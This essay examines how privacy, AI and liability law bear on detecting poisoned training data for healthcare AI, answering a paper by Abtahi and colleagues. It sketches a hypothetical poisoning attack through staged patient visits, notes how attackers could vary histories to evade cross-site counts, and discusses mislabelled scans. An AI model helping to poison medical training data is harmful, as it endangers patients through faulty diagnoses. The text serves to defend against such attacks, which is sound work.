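Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law helps people who poison medical data. Their main example is a hypothetical attack that uses staged patient visits to poison the data. Detecting the pattern requires comparing many patients' records, which they say the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's GDPR restrict.

The 2025 preprint *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* refers to "privacy regulations that prevent pattern analysis". The published version softens this, calling the obstacles "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", which is much closer to what the laws provide.

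HIPAA lets a hospital use identifiable records without patients' permission for its own "health care operations", which include quality assessment, auditing and fraud detection. A hospital that searches its own records for false entries probably doesn't need the ethics-board approval, de-identification or data-use agreements that Abtahi and colleagues mention as conditions, because these mainly concern research or sharing. Staff must still use no more data than necessary. HIPAA's security rule also requires hospitals to protect electronic records from improper alteration and to examine activity in the systems that hold them.

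Comparing records between hospitals is harder but still possible. One hospital can generally share identifiable records with another for a quality or fraud check only if both have a relationship with the patient. However, HIPAA explicitly allows several hospitals to hire the same contractor to combine their records and analyse them for the hospitals' operations, which it calls "data aggregation". The restrictions do not apply to properly de-identified records.

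The GDPR is a bigger obstacle. A hospital needs both a general legal ground for using personal data and a specific exception for health data. Consent is one exception. Others cover scientific research and the quality and safety of health care or medical devices, but these usually depend on EU or national law, so the same check may need a different justification in another country. A public hospital carrying out its official tasks also can't use "legitimate interests" as its general legal ground. A large comparison across hospitals will often require a formal assessment of the privacy risks first.

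The GDPR restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person when software makes them alone. Explicit consent is only one of the exceptions, so the researchers overstate the law when they write that automated pattern analysis with such effects requires it. Flagging a record for a human reviewer, or leaving it out of a training set, would not normally be such a decision. The GDPR also requires hospitals to keep personal data accurate and secure, which is a reason to look for false records.

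Anti-discrimination laws limit when a clinic can turn away patients it considers suspicious, but a hospital can treat every patient and still exclude doubtful records from training. It would have to make sure that the exclusions did not mostly affect one group.

According to Abtahi and colleagues, most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking privacy rules. Given the size of GDPR fines, that fear is understandable, but official guidance on this use of data could reduce it without any change in the law. The AI Act's new Article 4a already lets providers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions, one of which is that no other party gets access to the data. There is no matching provision for poisoning, though comparing error rates by patient group could reveal both bias and poisoning.

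### Checking locally and sharing the totals

Many checks don't require hospitals to exchange records. Each site can look for duplicates, reread a sample of labels and count missed diagnoses by age group, then share only the results.

Totals across sites can reveal some patterns that no single site would notice. Suppose 30 clinics each have 5,000 visits a year, and about 20 visits at each clinic normally involve an unusual combination of symptoms. Attackers stage 300 visits with that combination, ten at each clinic. Each clinic then has about 30 cases instead of 20. If the cases occur independently, the standard deviation is about 4.5, so a clinic could mistake the rise for chance. Across all the clinics, the count rises from 600 to 900, while the standard deviation is only about 24. Secure aggregation could produce that total without revealing any clinic's own count.

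The clinics would have to know which combination to count, and an attacker could vary the histories to make that harder. A dishonest site could again report false figures. Finding one person under different names at several clinics would still require comparing some personal data. Small counts may also identify someone, such as "one patient with this rare tumour" at a village clinic. Local checks therefore answer much of the privacy argument, but they work best for faults that somebody has already thought of.

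### Five hundred scans from one diagnostic centre

Suppose a diagnostic centre in the EU supplies 500 chest scans, labelled "cancer" or "no cancer", to a company that will start selling a cancer detector in 2029. If the present rules still apply then, the work divides as follows:

| Task | Diagnostic centre | Device maker |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Needs a legal ground for sharing identifiable scans | Needs its own legal ground for using them |
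| Origin and labelling method | Supplies the details that the contract requires | Must document them under the AI Act |
| Wrong labels | Must keep its own patient records accurate | Must make the training data as free of errors as possible |
| Poisoning | Must secure its own systems | Must take appropriate measures against it |

The maker can't meet its duty by simply trusting the centre's labels. If five of the 500 scans are mislabelled, a random sample of 50 has only about a 41% chance of including any of them. At the five minutes per image assumed earlier, one radiologist could reread all 500 in about 42 hours, so the maker would have little excuse for checking only a few. Where a scan alone can't settle the diagnosis, the maker needs the biopsy result. The centre should therefore keep a confidential code linking each scan to the patient's notes, even if it removes names before sharing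 the scans.

Article 10 of the AI Act puts no direct duty on the centre. The European Parliament and Council require a written agreement between a provider and any third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system, and have added fines for breaking this rule. The list doesn't mention datasets, so a centre that labels scans for the maker might count as supplying a service, while one that only hands over existing scans might not. In either case, the maker would be wise to have a contract that lets it inspect the labelling and requires the centre to report errors it finds later.

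If the detector misses a cancer because of the wrong labels, the patient would normally bring a product liability claim against the maker. New EU liability rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, and a patient who proves that a defect caused harm doesn't have to prove negligence. The maker could then try to recover its losses from the centre if the contract promised accurate labels. An employee who falsified the labels might also face prosecution under national law, if prosecutors could show that it was deliberate.

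In the United States, the centre would usually remove identifying information from the scans before supplying them, and the FDA would expect the manufacturer to provide evidence that the labels were sound. Under the draft guidance, the manufacturer would report who labelled the scans and how they resolved disagreements. The centre's liability for wrong labels would depend mainly on its contract and on state law.
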